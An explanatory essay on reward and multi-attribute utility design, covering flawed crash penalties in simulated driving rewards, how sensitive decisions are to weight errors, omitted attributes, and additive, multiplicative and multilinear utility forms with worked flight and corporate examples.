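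In the first row, the car earns a point for every metre of progress, while total damage in a collision subtracts only 0.00002 points. At the roundabout, the car loses 10 points for a crash but earns 49 for each second of driving, so it recovers the loss in about a fifth of a second. The penalty would have to exceed 661 points for crashing halfway to score worse than staying parked. In the third row, the main problem is the speed penalty rather than the crash penalty. A parked car loses so many points for being below the desired speed that almost anything else scores better.

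For the two functions that passed, the researchers calculated the point of indifference, p. For the left turn, which is about 20 metres long, p is 0.83, allowing a crash every 110 metres. For the drive through a crowd, which is 40 metres long, p is 0.96, allowing a crash about every kilometre.

For comparison, the researchers estimated how often American drivers aged 16 and 17 would crash if they were legally drunk. Even the strictest of the nine functions would favour driving with a crash rate 2,000 times as high. The estimate is rough, because they multiplied the crash rate of all drivers that age by 37, but even a hundredfold error wouldn't change the conclusion.

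The scores also depend on speeds and route lengths that the researchers assumed when the publications didn't give them. The researchers expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same overall result. One of the seven functions that failed the first check was for a racing game, where crashing matters less. Without it, six of the remaining eight functions failed. All nine were for simulations, so the results don't show that any real car used such a function.

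The calculations don't discount rewards, although nearly all the teams trained their agents with a discount factor. Discounting can make the problem worse. With a factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty 30 seconds away counts for about 5 per cent of its full value, while the car earns its reward for progress immediately.

Designers who tune by trial and error, as most of these teams did, could easily miss such flaws. All nine functions score arriving above crashing, so an agent that learns to arrive looks as if it has the right priorities. Staying parked would be the better choice only when the car could not drive safely, for example on an icy road, and an engineer who watches a competent agent on a clear road never sees it face that choice.

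A related problem affects rewards for particular ways of driving, which the researchers found in 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed. One function penalises every lane change. This may encourage steady driving on an ordinary road, but it also penalises a car that changes lanes to keep away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

### The case for a low crash penalty

A practical reason to keep the penalty low is that an agent crashes constantly when it starts learning. If each crash carries a large penalty, the agent may correctly learn that it scores best by standing still, and then it never gets the practice it needs to improve.

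*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* replies that the reward function is supposed to define the task, so it shouldn't depend on how well the current agent drives. A penalty low enough for a beginner will be too low once the agent has improved. The researchers suggest starting with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value by the end of training.

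This is a good argument against leaving the penalty low permanently, but it doesn't prove that an agent can learn under the proper penalty. The researchers didn't test either suggestion, and they list such a demonstration as future work.

### Later driving rewards

These figures describe research from 2020 and earlier and may not be typical of newer work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still describes tuning the weights by hand as difficult, because designers have no intuitive guidelines for balancing the objectives. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts the rewards in published work by purpose, such as safety or comfort, and shows how common each type is. This helps designers spot a missing attribute, but a function can penalize collisions and still rank a crash above staying parked. Designers have to add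 up the score for a whole trip to check for this error.

The checks are easy to apply to newer functions. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a simulated car 25 points for success, −10 for hitting another vehicle, and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Driving off the road also costs 15 points. If the rest of the trip is the same, we can find the gamble between success and hitting a pedestrian that scores the same as certainly hitting a vehicle:

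−10 = 25p − 15(1 − p), so p = 0.125.

One line of algebra shows that, by these numbers, hitting a vehicle for certain is exactly as bad as a gamble with a 7/8 chance of hitting a pedestrian and a 1/8 chance of success. Few people would accept that gamble. The comparison doesn't show that the car would drive dangerously, because the full function also has terms for speed, progress and smoothness, and engineers can limit risk by means other than the reward.

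## How much do errors in the parameters change the decision?

An error in a weight matters only if it changes which option ranks first, and even then the new top option may be nearly as good as the old one. Suppose the colleague's original weights for the traveller were right after all: 0.20 for class, 0.25 for connections, 0.30 for duration and 0.25 for delay. Ticket A scores 0.665 and ticket B scores 0.645. If he had weighted every attribute at 0.25 instead, A would have scored 0.625 and B 0.650, and he would have booked the wrong ticket. By the right weights, B is only 0.02 worse than A, which is as bad for her as a drop of two percentage points in her chance of getting the best flight rather than the worst.

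### Why small errors usually cost little

Whatever flights were on offer, equal weights could never cost her more than 0.10. Let w be the right weights and v the wrong ones. Let x be the best option under w, y the option that wins under v, and xᵢ and yᵢ their scores on attribute i. Since y does at least as well as x under v,

loss = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ Σ |wᵢ − vᵢ|.

The last step holds because two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. Equal weights are wrong by 0.05 each for class and duration, which gives the limit of 0.10. The loss reaches that limit only if the two tickets differ as much as possible on both class and duration.

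The best-known evidence that weights matter little comes from research on prediction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared several ways of combining test scores and similar information to predict an outcome. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome. For the random weights, he and Bernard Corrigan drew 10,000 sets for each problem and fixed only the sign of each weight, so that a better test score always raised the prediction.

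| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Weights fitted to other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades (90 students) | 0.33 and 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers (111 students) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

(Two groups of judges predicted the grades. The judges' figure in the last row covers only 23 of the students.)

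Equal weights beat the judges every time, and beat the fitted weights in two problems out of three. The fitted weights did best in the problem with by far the most patients. Fitted weights can overfit a small sample, so Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor before trusting them.

Dawes attributes the success of crude weights to what von Winterfeldt and Edwards called a flat maximum. The curve of prediction quality against the weights is nearly level around its peak, so weights close to the best ones do almost as well. Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976) shows why for the case of one predictor. If the predictor and the outcome both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a coefficient that is wrong by e leaves an extra e² of the variance unexplained. An error of 0.1 therefore leaves an extra 1 per cent unexplained, and an error of 0.05 leaves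 an extra quarter of 1 per cent.

With several uncorrelated predictors, the losses add up. Wainer supposed that the true coefficients were equally likely to be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and replaced them all with 0.5. The average squared error is 1/48, so the expected loss is about 2 per cent of the variance per predictor, or about 6 per cent for three predictors, which is still modest. (Wainer gives 1/96 for the average squared error, but he leaves out the density of the uniform distribution.)

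This theorem assumes that the largest coefficient is at most three times the smallest. Wainer says this is no real restriction, because people can drop predictors that hardly matter. But some utility functions need far more unequal weights, such as a driving reward that gives 10 points for arriving and has to subtract nearly 100,000 for a crash.

Einhorn and Hogarth, whose 1975 paper Wainer summarises, were more cautious than he was. They listed several advantages of equal weights, including that unusual cases in the data don't affect them, but didn't recommend them when a large sample shows that the true weights differ from one another.

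The argument only partly applies to preferences. Like estimates from a small sample, the traveller's answers contain errors, so if her true weights are nearly equal, equal weights could be closer to them than her stated weights. However, no later grade or diagnosis will show which are closer. Dawes also put all his predictors on a common scale first, and calls equal weights "nonsensical" without that step. Even with every score on a common scale from 0 to 1, if the graduate's job offers differed by only $100 in salary, equal weights would make that $100 worth as much as ten days of holiday.

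*Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities* (Fischer, 1972) provides more direct evidence on preferences. In its experiment, five students evaluated 18 imaginary compact cars with nine attributes, such as stopping distance and the comfort of the rear seat. Each student built three additive models of their own preferences, one from ratings, one from dollar trade-offs and one from standard gambles. On a scale of 0 to 100, the scores from any two of a student's models typically differed by 6 to 9 points. When the students used the same three methods to judge whole cars, the differences were 9 to 15 points. The models were therefore fairly robust to how their parameters were set, at least for this very small group.

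### When the options trade off against each other

Fischer gave his cars their features mostly at random, so some were better than others in nearly every way. Any sensible weights will rank those better cars higher. Real choices can be harder, because people have often discarded the obviously inferior options before they start comparing.

Suppose one person scores options as 2X + Y and another as X + 2Y, where X and Y are two attributes with the same spread. If the correlation between X and Y is ρ, the correlation between the two people's scores is

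(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ).

| Correlation between the attributes | Correlation between the two scores |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 |

Dawes cites the 0.80 figure for uncorrelated attributes as evidence that weights matter little, and says the result seems to hold generally as long as the attributes aren't negatively correlated. When they are strongly negatively correlated, the two people can disagree completely.

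Flights show both situations. Flights with fewer connections are usually shorter. The table below uses the scores for each attribute from the traveller's table, and its last two columns give one attribute twice the weight of the other.

| Flight | Duration | Connections | Total if duration counts double | Total if connections count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, one connection | 1 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
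| 10 hours, non-stop | 0.8 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 12 hours, one connection | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 14 hours, two connections | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

A different flight ranks first under each set of weights, but the same two flights score well above the others under both. Choosing with the wrong set loses 0.03 or 0.13 in utility, depending on which set is right.

Now suppose all the flights are non-stop, and the airlines with shorter schedules are late more often. The delay score is an average over the possible delays.

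| Flight | Duration | Delay | Total if duration counts double | Total if delay counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 10 hours | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 12 hours | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 14 hours | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Reversing the weights reverses the whole ranking, so the flight ranked first is the worst of the four. Under the correct weights, it scores 0.27 lower than the best flight. With equal weights, all four flights score 0.55, so the scores give no basis for choosing among them.

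None of these four flights dominates another, meaning that none is at least as good as another on both attributes and better on one. With two attributes, removing dominated options always leaves a list like this, in which every improvement in one attribute comes with a loss in the other. With more attributes, one option can beat another on several at once, but a much weaker negative correlation is enough to make the options hard to separate. The average correlation among ten equally spread attributes can't fall below −1/9. At that limit, every option has the same unweighted total, so equal weights can't separate them.

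*Equal or Differential Weighting for Multi-Attribute Decisions: There Are No Free Lunches* examines negative correlations of this kind and calculates how much expected utility people lose by using the wrong weights.

One of Dawes's examples may illustrate this. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new bullet that would stop an attacker more effectively, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the three ratings equally. The highest-scoring bullet had more stopping power than the existing one and was less likely to injure people or threaten bystanders, and everyone accepted it.

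The new bullet beat the old one on all three attributes, so any positive weights would have favoured the change, not only the equal weights that Dawes credits with the success. The weights mattered only for choosing which new bullet to adopt, since eight of the candidates were undominated. Equal weights weren't neutral in that choice, because the two kinds of harm were almost perfectly correlated. Harm therefore got about two thirds of the total weight and stopping power one third.

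### How large an error has to be

Fischer also measured the effect of larger errors by simulation. He generated 1,000 random outcomes with uncorrelated attributes and scored them with three sets of weights. The most important attribute had 81 times the weight of the least important in the first set and 9 times in the second, with the attributes in the same order. The third set weighted all the attributes equally.

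| Attributes | 81:1 and 9:1 | 9:1 and equal | 81:1 and equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.977 | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| 5 | 0.967 | 0.865 | 0.736 |
| 9 | 0.968 | 0.888 | 0.768 |

The correlations in the first column are high even though the ratios differ ninefold, so getting the order of importance right helps a lot. Fischer calls additive models relatively insensitive to errors in the weights, but adds that gross errors seriously bias the results.

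Errors in the weights can also lead to many wrong choices even when the correlation is high. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two sets of weights with a correlation of 0.977 rank about 7 per cent of pairs differently. This rises to about 17 per cent at 0.855 and 23 per cent at 0.756. Most of these reversals involve outcomes with similar scores, so they do less harm than one might expect from the percentages.

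Errors in the single-attribute functions can be just as large. Fischer replaced several curves with straight lines and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. For a gentle curve, the correlation was still about 0.97. For a steep curve, which rose 63 per cent of its height in the first tenth of the range, it was only about 0.7. Adding one correct point in the middle of the range raised this to about 0.86, and three points raised it to 0.97. These figures hardly changed with the number of attributes. Fischer concluded that an analyst seldom needs more than three to five intermediate points per attribute.

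Choosing the wrong formula can do more damage than either kind of error. When Fischer used a sum to approximate a function that also included the product of all nine attributes, the correlation between the two was 0.48.

### Reward weights for a simulated arm

Reward functions for learning agents can also tolerate large changes in their weights. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 agents to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the agent had to use the arm to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward had three weighted terms: a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the distance between finger and button, and a penalty for effort.

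Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 gave a 100 per cent success rate, though agents took longer to learn with the largest weights. With a bonus of 0.25, the finger usually approached the button without pressing it. Varying the distance weight between 0.1 and 10 made little difference to success, although some agents with low weights hit the button with the back of the hand and needed several attempts.

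The effort weight needed more careful tuning. The researchers tested four ways of measuring effort, with the distance weight at 1 and the bonus at 8. Effort weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success for some of the measures. With weights above 10, agents trained with three of the four measures either failed completely or could press only the nearest button. The fourth measure, which penalised the square of the muscle signals, worked over the widest range of weights.

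The difference between aligned and conflicting attributes probably explains much of this. Moving the finger to the button reduces the distance penalty and makes the bonus possible, so an agent should do roughly the same thing whichever of the two counts more. The effort penalty conflicts with both, because the arm uses the least effort when it doesn't move. Selder and colleagues conclude that designers must balance effort against distance but don't need one exact set of weights.

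The safe range also depended on the task. When the finger had to follow a moving target, bonus weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 made the agent less accurate. In this task the agent could earn the bonus at every moment instead of once per button, so the same weight added up to a much larger reward.

### Leaving an attribute out

Removing a term from the reward function did more harm than most changes to the term's weight. In the button task, agents trained without the bonus or without the distance penalty succeeded less than 25 per cent of the time. Agents without the distance penalty rarely learned to reach the right button, while those without the bonus reached it but touched it from the side, because they got no reward for pressing it.

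An attribute that the designer leaves out effectively has a weight of zero, and adjusting the other weights can't correct that. How much harm the omission does depends on how many options the optimiser can search. Suppose a program divides 30 staff hours a day at a depot between loading, cleaning and safety checks. The benefit of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours on a task help most, and the three benefits count equally.

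| What the program maximises | Hours of loading, cleaning, checks | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All three benefits, correctly weighted | 10, 10, 10 | 9.49 |
| All three, with checks at half their proper weight | 13.3, 13.3, 3.3 | 9.13 |
| Loading and cleaning only | 15, 15, 0 | 7.75 |
| Loading and cleaning only, but every roster has at least 6 hours of checks | 12, 12, 6 | 9.38 |

Halving the weight on safety checks reduces the benefit by about 4 per cent. The program still schedules some checks, because the first few hours are the most valuable. Omitting checks from the function reduces the benefit by 18 per cent, because the function then counts any time spent on them as wasted. In the last row, the program can only choose among rosters that a manager has written. Every roster includes checks, so the omission reduces the benefit by only about 1 per cent. Someone who tested the function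 on the manager's rosters would see almost nothing wrong with it, and the fault would appear only when the program started writing its own rosters.

The harm in this example is limited because neither the hours spent on checks nor their benefit can fall below zero. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a general model in which attributes compete for limited resources and the agent's objective omits some of them. They proved that, under certain conditions, optimising such an objective indefinitely makes true utility arbitrarily low. The proof doesn't establish how many real tasks meet those conditions.

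Searching many options also magnifies ordinary random errors. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the highest score tends to be too high, even if the scores are right on average. For example, suppose all the options are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the winner's score will be too high by about 0.08 with ten options and about 0.13 with a hundred. Choosing the winner does no harm in this case, but when the options differ in quality, a worse one can win because its score is too high.

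### Testing whether the choice would change

Sensitivity analysis checks whether changing the parameters changes the recommendation. In the one-way version, an analyst changes one parameter at a time and keeps the others fixed. For example, the colleague could raise and lower each of his original weights by 10 per cent in turn. Ticket A would stay ahead of ticket B every time, and he might conclude that the choice is safe.

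But suppose that class and delay are both 10 per cent too low, and connections and duration are both 10 per cent too high. With the corrected weights of 0.22, 0.225, 0.27 and 0.275, B wins by 0.011. None of these errors changes the decision alone, and a one-way analysis never combines them. Selder and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, because they varied one weight at a time around a baseline.

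*Sensitivity analysis incorporating fuzzy evaluation for scaling constants of multiattribute utility functions* (Nishizaki, Katagiri and Hayashida) reviews methods that vary all the weights together. Barron and Schmidt's method finds the smallest change, measured by the sum of the squared changes, that would make another option score as high as the preferred one. For tickets A and B, the colleague would only need to change the weights to 0.221 for class, 0.238 for connections, 0.288 for duration and 0.253 for delay. Few people could claim to know their weights precisely enough to rule out such a small change.

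Nishizaki and colleagues propose asking people for a range instead of an exact answer to each preference question. The analyst then checks whether any weights within those ranges would change the choice. If each of the traveller's weights could be off by 0.02 in either direction, they could be 0.22, 0.23, 0.28 and 0.27, in which case B would win.

Another approach, from Butler et al., is to draw all the weights at random many times and record which option wins. The result depends heavily on which weights are allowed. A beats B in 48 per cent of draws if every combination is equally likely, but in more than 99 per cent if the analyst keeps only the combinations in which duration has the largest weight and class the smallest, as in the colleague's table. Neither figure is the probability that A is right for the traveller, because nobody knows how likely the various errors are. Errors can also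 go in the same direction. For example, if the colleague has split one objective into several attributes, the weights on those attributes may all be too high.

It also helps to ask how much worse the wrong choice would be. Small changes in the weights can reverse the choice between A and B, but so little is at stake that interviewing the traveller for another hour to settle it may not be worthwhile.

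All these methods can miss errors in the parts of the function that the analyst doesn't vary. If premium economy should score 0.7 instead of 0.6, B ties with A under the same weights. And if ticket A's flight leaves at three in the morning, analyzing these four weights won't reveal the problem, because departure time isn't in the table.

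## Which independence assumptions reduce the number of parameters, and when do they fail?

The additive formula reduces the traveller's 223 utilities to eleven free parameters, but it assumes that her attributes don't interact. Decision analysts also use two weaker assumptions, which allow some interaction but require more parameters. *Utility Functions for Multiattributed Consequences* (1972) derived formulas of this kind, with the additive one as a special case, and gave a procedure for checking whether a person's preferences satisfy the assumptions. Someone can violate all of these assumptions and still be rational, since none of them follows from the axioms of expected utility.

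### Additive independence

Suppose the traveller is flying to an important meeting, and an analyst offers her two coin tosses between flights that differ only in class and delay.

- Toss 1: business class and on time, or economy and four hours late.
- Toss 2: business class and four hours late, or economy and on time.

Both tosses give her an even chance of business class and an even chance of arriving on time. Under additive independence, only these separate probabilities matter, so she should be indifferent between them. *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (Ha and Haddawy, 1997) notes that additive independence is necessary and sufficient for the additive form, u = Σ wᵢuᵢ.

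She may well prefer toss 1, because she flies business class to arrive rested, and being rested is little use if she misses the meeting. Other attributes produce the opposite preference. A hospital manager with two backup generators would much rather have exactly one work, chosen by a coin toss, than face an even chance of both working or neither.

Adjusting the weights can't correct this kind of error, as an example from Ha and Haddawy shows. Suppose a person's true utility is the product of her scores on two attributes. Plan A has an even chance of scoring (1, 0) or (0, 1). Plan B has a quarter chance of each of those, and otherwise scores 1/3 on both. On each attribute, A averages 1/2 and B averages 5/12, so any weighted sum of the scores favours A. But one of A's scores is always 0, so its utility is always 0, while B's expected utility is 1/18.

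The example works because a good level of one attribute tends to come with a bad level of the other. Ha and Haddawy prove that if the attributes vary independently within each plan, a plan that is better on every attribute is also better overall, even under the weakest of the three assumptions.

### Utility independence

The two weaker assumptions rely on utility independence. An attribute is utility independent if a person's preferences among gambles over that attribute don't depend on the levels at which the other attributes are fixed.

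To test whether delay is utility independent, the analyst describes an eight-hour flight in business class and asks the traveler what guaranteed delay would be as bad as a coin toss between arriving on time and arriving four hours late. Suppose she says 100 minutes. The analyst then asks the same question about a sixteen-hour flight in economy. If she says 100 minutes again, and her answers to other gambles also match, delay is utility independent, even if she cares much more about delays on one flight than on the other.

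If she passes the test, the analyst needs only one curve for delay. Since utility functions that agree about every gamble can differ only in their zero and unit, the curve for delay on any flight is the same curve, shifted and stretched:

u(delay, rest) = g(rest) + h(rest) × u_delay(delay), with h(rest) > 0.

Here "rest" stands for the flight's class, connections and duration. The number g is the flight's utility with the worst delay, and h is how much delay matters on that flight.

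There are 45 combinations of class, connections and duration. Without utility independence, the analyst has to find the utility of all five delays for each combination. With it, he needs only the utilities of the best and worst delays for each combination, plus three points in the middle of the shared curve. That makes 45 × 2 + 3 = 93 numbers, or 91 after he sets the utilities of the best and worst flights to 1 and 0.

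### The multiplicative form

Mutual utility independence requires every group of attributes, as well as every single one, to be utility independent of the rest. If it holds, the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form is

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

The scaling constant kᵢ is the utility of an outcome with attribute i at its best level and all the others at their worst. The extra constant k follows from the others, because the best outcome has to score 1:

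1 + k = (1 + kk₁)(1 + kk₂) … (1 + kkₙ).

With two attributes, the formula expands to

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + kk₁k₂u₁u₂.

With more attributes, the function has a product term for every combination of them, and k affects the size of all these terms. If the kᵢ sum to less than 1, k is positive, and good levels reinforce each other, as they do for the traveller with a meeting. If the sum is more than 1, k is between −1 and 0, and one good level partly makes up for the lack of another, as with the generators. If the sum is exactly 1, the function is additive.

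Checking every group of attributes would take 14 checks for the traveller's four attributes and 1,022 for ten. *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Sicherman, 1975) states a theorem that makes most of these checks unnecessary when there are at least three attributes. The analyst checks that one attribute is utility independent, and that the trade-off between it and each of the others doesn't depend on the remaining ones. This takes four checks for the traveller and ten for ten attributes, although each check involves several questions.

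For example, the analyst could ask the traveller to choose between business class with two connections and economy non-stop, first when both journeys take sixteen hours and then when both take eight, with neither arriving late. In any multiplicative function, the two options share the same factor for duration, so duration can't affect which one scores higher, and she should make the same choice both times. But many people would choose business class for sixteen hours and the non-stop flight for eight, because a comfortable seat matters more on a long journey.

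A multiplicative function can be hard to tell apart from an additive one, because taking logarithms of the formula turns the product into a sum. An additive function with differently shaped curves would therefore give the same ranking of all outcomes that are certain, and the two functions would differ only in how they rank gambles. If the traveller's colleague tests an additive table only on outcomes that are certain, he could match all her choices and still get her attitude to risk wrong.

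### Tuning the constants of a multiplicative function

Suppose the traveller cares only about delay and class, with constants of k₁ = 0.4 for delay and k₂ = 0.3 for class. Then

1 + k = (1 + 0.4k)(1 + 0.3k) = 1 + 0.7k + 0.12k²,

so 0.3k = 0.12k², and k = 2.5. (The other solution, k = 0, gives the additive form, which doesn't fit because 0.4 and 0.3 don't sum to 1.) The utility function is

u = 0.4u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.3u₁u₂.

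Her colleague now decides that punctuality should count for more and raises k₁ to 0.5. The same calculation gives k = 0.2/0.15, or about 1.33, and the function becomes

u = 0.5u₁ + 0.3u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂.

The table shows what each improvement is worth before and after the change.

| Improvement | k₁ = 0.4 | k₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours late to on time, in economy | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Four hours late to on time, in business class | 0.7 | 0.7 |
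| Economy to business class, when four hours late | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economy to business class, when on time | 0.6 | 0.5 |

He wanted punctuality to matter more, but it matters more only in economy. Business class has also become less valuable on flights that arrive on time, although he did not change its constant. Raising k₁ to 0.7 would eliminate the interaction, and raising it to 0.8 would make the interaction negative, so business class would matter less on a punctual flight than on a late one.

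He might instead raise k₁ to 0.5 and leave k at 2.5. The best flight would then score 1.175. Dividing every utility by 1.175 brings that score back to 1 but also reduces k₁ to about 0.43, so he doesn't get the 0.5 he typed in.

The weights of an additive function also affect each other, but only because they have to sum to 1. If the colleague raises one weight and rescales the others, the ratios between those others stay the same. In the multiplicative form, changing one constant also changes how strongly all the attributes interact, so he can't set the constants one at a time and expect his earlier judgements to remain correct.

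### The multilinear form

The weakest of the three assumptions is that each attribute is utility independent on its own. For the traveller, applying this to delay reduced 223 numbers to 91. Adding duration leaves 40, adding class leaves 29, and adding connections leaves 22. Eight of these 22 are points on the curves. The other 14 are the utilities of flights on which every attribute is at its best or worst level, except the two flights that are best on everything or worst on everything.

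The result is the multilinear form, with its separate constant for every combination of attributes:

u = Σ kᵢuᵢ + Σ kᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + … + k₁₂…ₙu₁u₂…uₙ.

This form can represent a traveller who values comfort more on long flights. For example, her utility could be

0.35 × class + 0.25 × connections + 0.35 × duration + 0.25 × delay − 0.20 × class × duration,

where each word stands for her score on that attribute. An eight-hour flight scores 1 for duration and a sixteen-hour flight scores 0. Business class therefore adds 0.35 on the longest flights but only 0.15 on the shortest. A non-stop flight always adds 0.25, so she chooses business class for sixteen hours and the non-stop flight for eight.

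Even this assumption can fail. Suppose all the flights leave at the same time, and her meeting starts twelve and a half hours later. On an eight-hour flight, she would rather be an hour late for certain than toss a coin between arriving on time and arriving four hours late, because she will make the meeting either way and the coin toss has a longer average delay. On a twelve-hour flight, she prefers the coin toss, because a certain delay of one hour would make her miss the meeting and the toss gives her an even chance of getting there. Stretching or shifting a single curve for delay cannot produce both preferences.

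In an example that involves no risk, Abbas values a peanut butter and jelly sandwich with a formula that depends partly on the ratio of the two fillings. If the ideal ratio equals the ratio of the two ideal thicknesses, then halving the jelly from its ideal amount lowers the best thickness of peanut butter to about 61 per cent of its usual ideal. Whether someone prefers a thicker or thinner layer of peanut butter can therefore depend on how much jelly they have.

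### How many parameters each form needs

An attribute with s levels needs s − 2 points on its curve in all three forms. That makes eight points for the flights and 30 for ten attributes with five levels each. The forms differ in how many scaling constants they add.

| Form | Free scaling constants | Parameters for the flights | Parameters for ten attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | n − 1 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 30 + 9 = 39 |
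| Multiplicative | n | 8 + 4 = 12 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| Multilinear | 2ⁿ − 2 | 8 + 14 = 22 | 30 + 1,022 = 1,052 |
| No assumption | none | 223 | 9,765,623 |

The additive form has n weights that sum to 1, so n − 1 of them are free. The multiplicative form has n free constants, which determine k. The multilinear form has 2ⁿ − 1 constants that also sum to 1, so 2ⁿ − 2 of them are free.

The multiplicative form allows interactions with only one extra parameter, while the multilinear form needs many more. At seven yes-or-no answers per parameter and 30 answers a sitting, ten attributes would take ten sittings with the multiplicative form and 246 with the multilinear. Utility independence makes the multilinear form far smaller than the full table, but the number of parameters still grows exponentially. Each further attribute roughly doubles the number of constants, which reaches 1,048,575 with twenty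 attributes.

*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes an early study that assessed multilinear functions in practice. Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots to judge how safe it was to land with different cloud ceilings, visibility and amounts of remaining fuel. Each pilot's function had three curves and eight scaling constants (seven by the count used here, which fixes the worst outcome at 0). The pilots then chose the safer situation in each of 40 pairs, and Yntema and Klem judged that the functions matched these choices satisfactorily. The study had only three attributes, so it provides little evidence on whether people could assess the thousand or so constants that ten attributes require.

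### The analyst's dilemma

*A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* describes two options for an analyst when the evidence suggests that mutual utility independence fails. She can still use an additive or multiplicative function, knowing that it only approximates the person's preferences, or she can use a multilinear function, whose assessment may be too long to finish. Ha and Haddawy have the impression that analysts often choose the approximation. They add that analysts usually give up on assessing multilinear functions with more than three attributes.

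Keeney considers the additive and multiplicative forms the practical ones for four or more attributes, and says they may still be good approximations when their independence conditions don't hold exactly. Keeney and Sicherman add that a decision may depend much more on the scaling constants than on small changes in a utility curve from one situation to another. If so, using one curve where the person has several slightly different ones would do little harm.

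That is a reasonable argument for small violations, but neither paper tests how large a violation has to be before it matters. For the traveller who values comfort on long flights, an additive or multiplicative function must rank business class with two connections and economy non-stop in the same order at every duration, so it will choose wrongly at either eight hours or sixteen. Either mistake lowers her utility by 0.10. When the interactions are strong, as in Fischer's simulation of a function with a nine-attribute product, a sum can be a much worse approximation.

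There are alternatives to assuming away all the interactions or assessing every one. The comfort-loving traveller's function has only one interaction, and ten of its fifteen constants are zero. An analyst who knew in advance which constants were zero could skip them. Ha and Haddawy instead suggest leaving the constants unknown and using the person's choices between a few options to rule out inferior ones.

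### A corporate utility function

In 1972 the engineering consultancy Woodward-Clyde listed twelve attributes to improve, including retained earnings, pay, geographical coverage and staff training. A planning committee gave each attribute a weight and used an additive function to find where the company fell furthest short. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) lists several faults in this function. The committee had set the weights without considering the attributes' ranges and had estimated the curves directly. The function couldn't handle uncertainty, and its additive form gave no way to examine how the objectives overlapped.

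Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president at one of the group's firms, built a new function from Nair's preferences. They first checked whether the trade-off between each pair of attributes depended on the other attributes. For most pairs, it did not. One exception came from a proposal to split base pay into separate attributes for senior principals, for junior principals and associates, and for candidates to become associates. It seemed reasonable to give up more retained earnings to raise the candidates' pay if the other two groups were getting large rises than if everyone was getting a small one. The trade-off between retained earnings and the candidates' pay therefore depended on the other groups' pay, because fairness between the groups mattered.

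After some changes, the list had ten attributes, and Nair judged that every pair now passed. He and Keeney also confirmed that retained earnings was utility independent of the rest. Together, these results meant the function had to be additive or multiplicative.

They then assessed the ten curves. The curve for retained earnings, which ranged from 0 to 8 per cent of fees, took five answers. Nair said that 4 per cent was as good as a coin toss between 2 and 8 per cent, and as good as a 75 per cent chance of 8 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of 0. He had already given 2 per cent a utility of 0.5, so the first answer gave 4 per cent a utility of 0.75. The second gave the same value, so the two answers were consistent.

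Specifying the curve for staff training took three answers and led Nair to correct an earlier mistake. The company measured training by the average level of its professionals' degrees, counting 1 for a bachelor's, 2 for a master's and 3 for a doctorate. The committee had chosen 2.25 as the ideal. Keeney and Nair worked out which mixtures of staff would produce each average. They found that if a quarter of the professionals had only a bachelor's degree, half would need a doctorate for the average to reach 2.25, so Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1.

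To set the scaling constants, Nair answered nine trade-off questions, each comparing two attributes. For example, he said that raising retained earnings from 0 to 3 per cent was worth as much as raising the retirement plan's annual growth from 0 to 30 per cent. These answers gave the ratios between the constants. To find their actual size, Keeney asked one more question, which he calls difficult. Nair had to compare a guaranteed outcome, with retained earnings at their best and the other nine attributes at their worst, to a gamble that would put all ten at their best or all ten at their worst. By trial and error, he decided that the two were equally good when the gamble had a 67 per cent chance of the best outcome.

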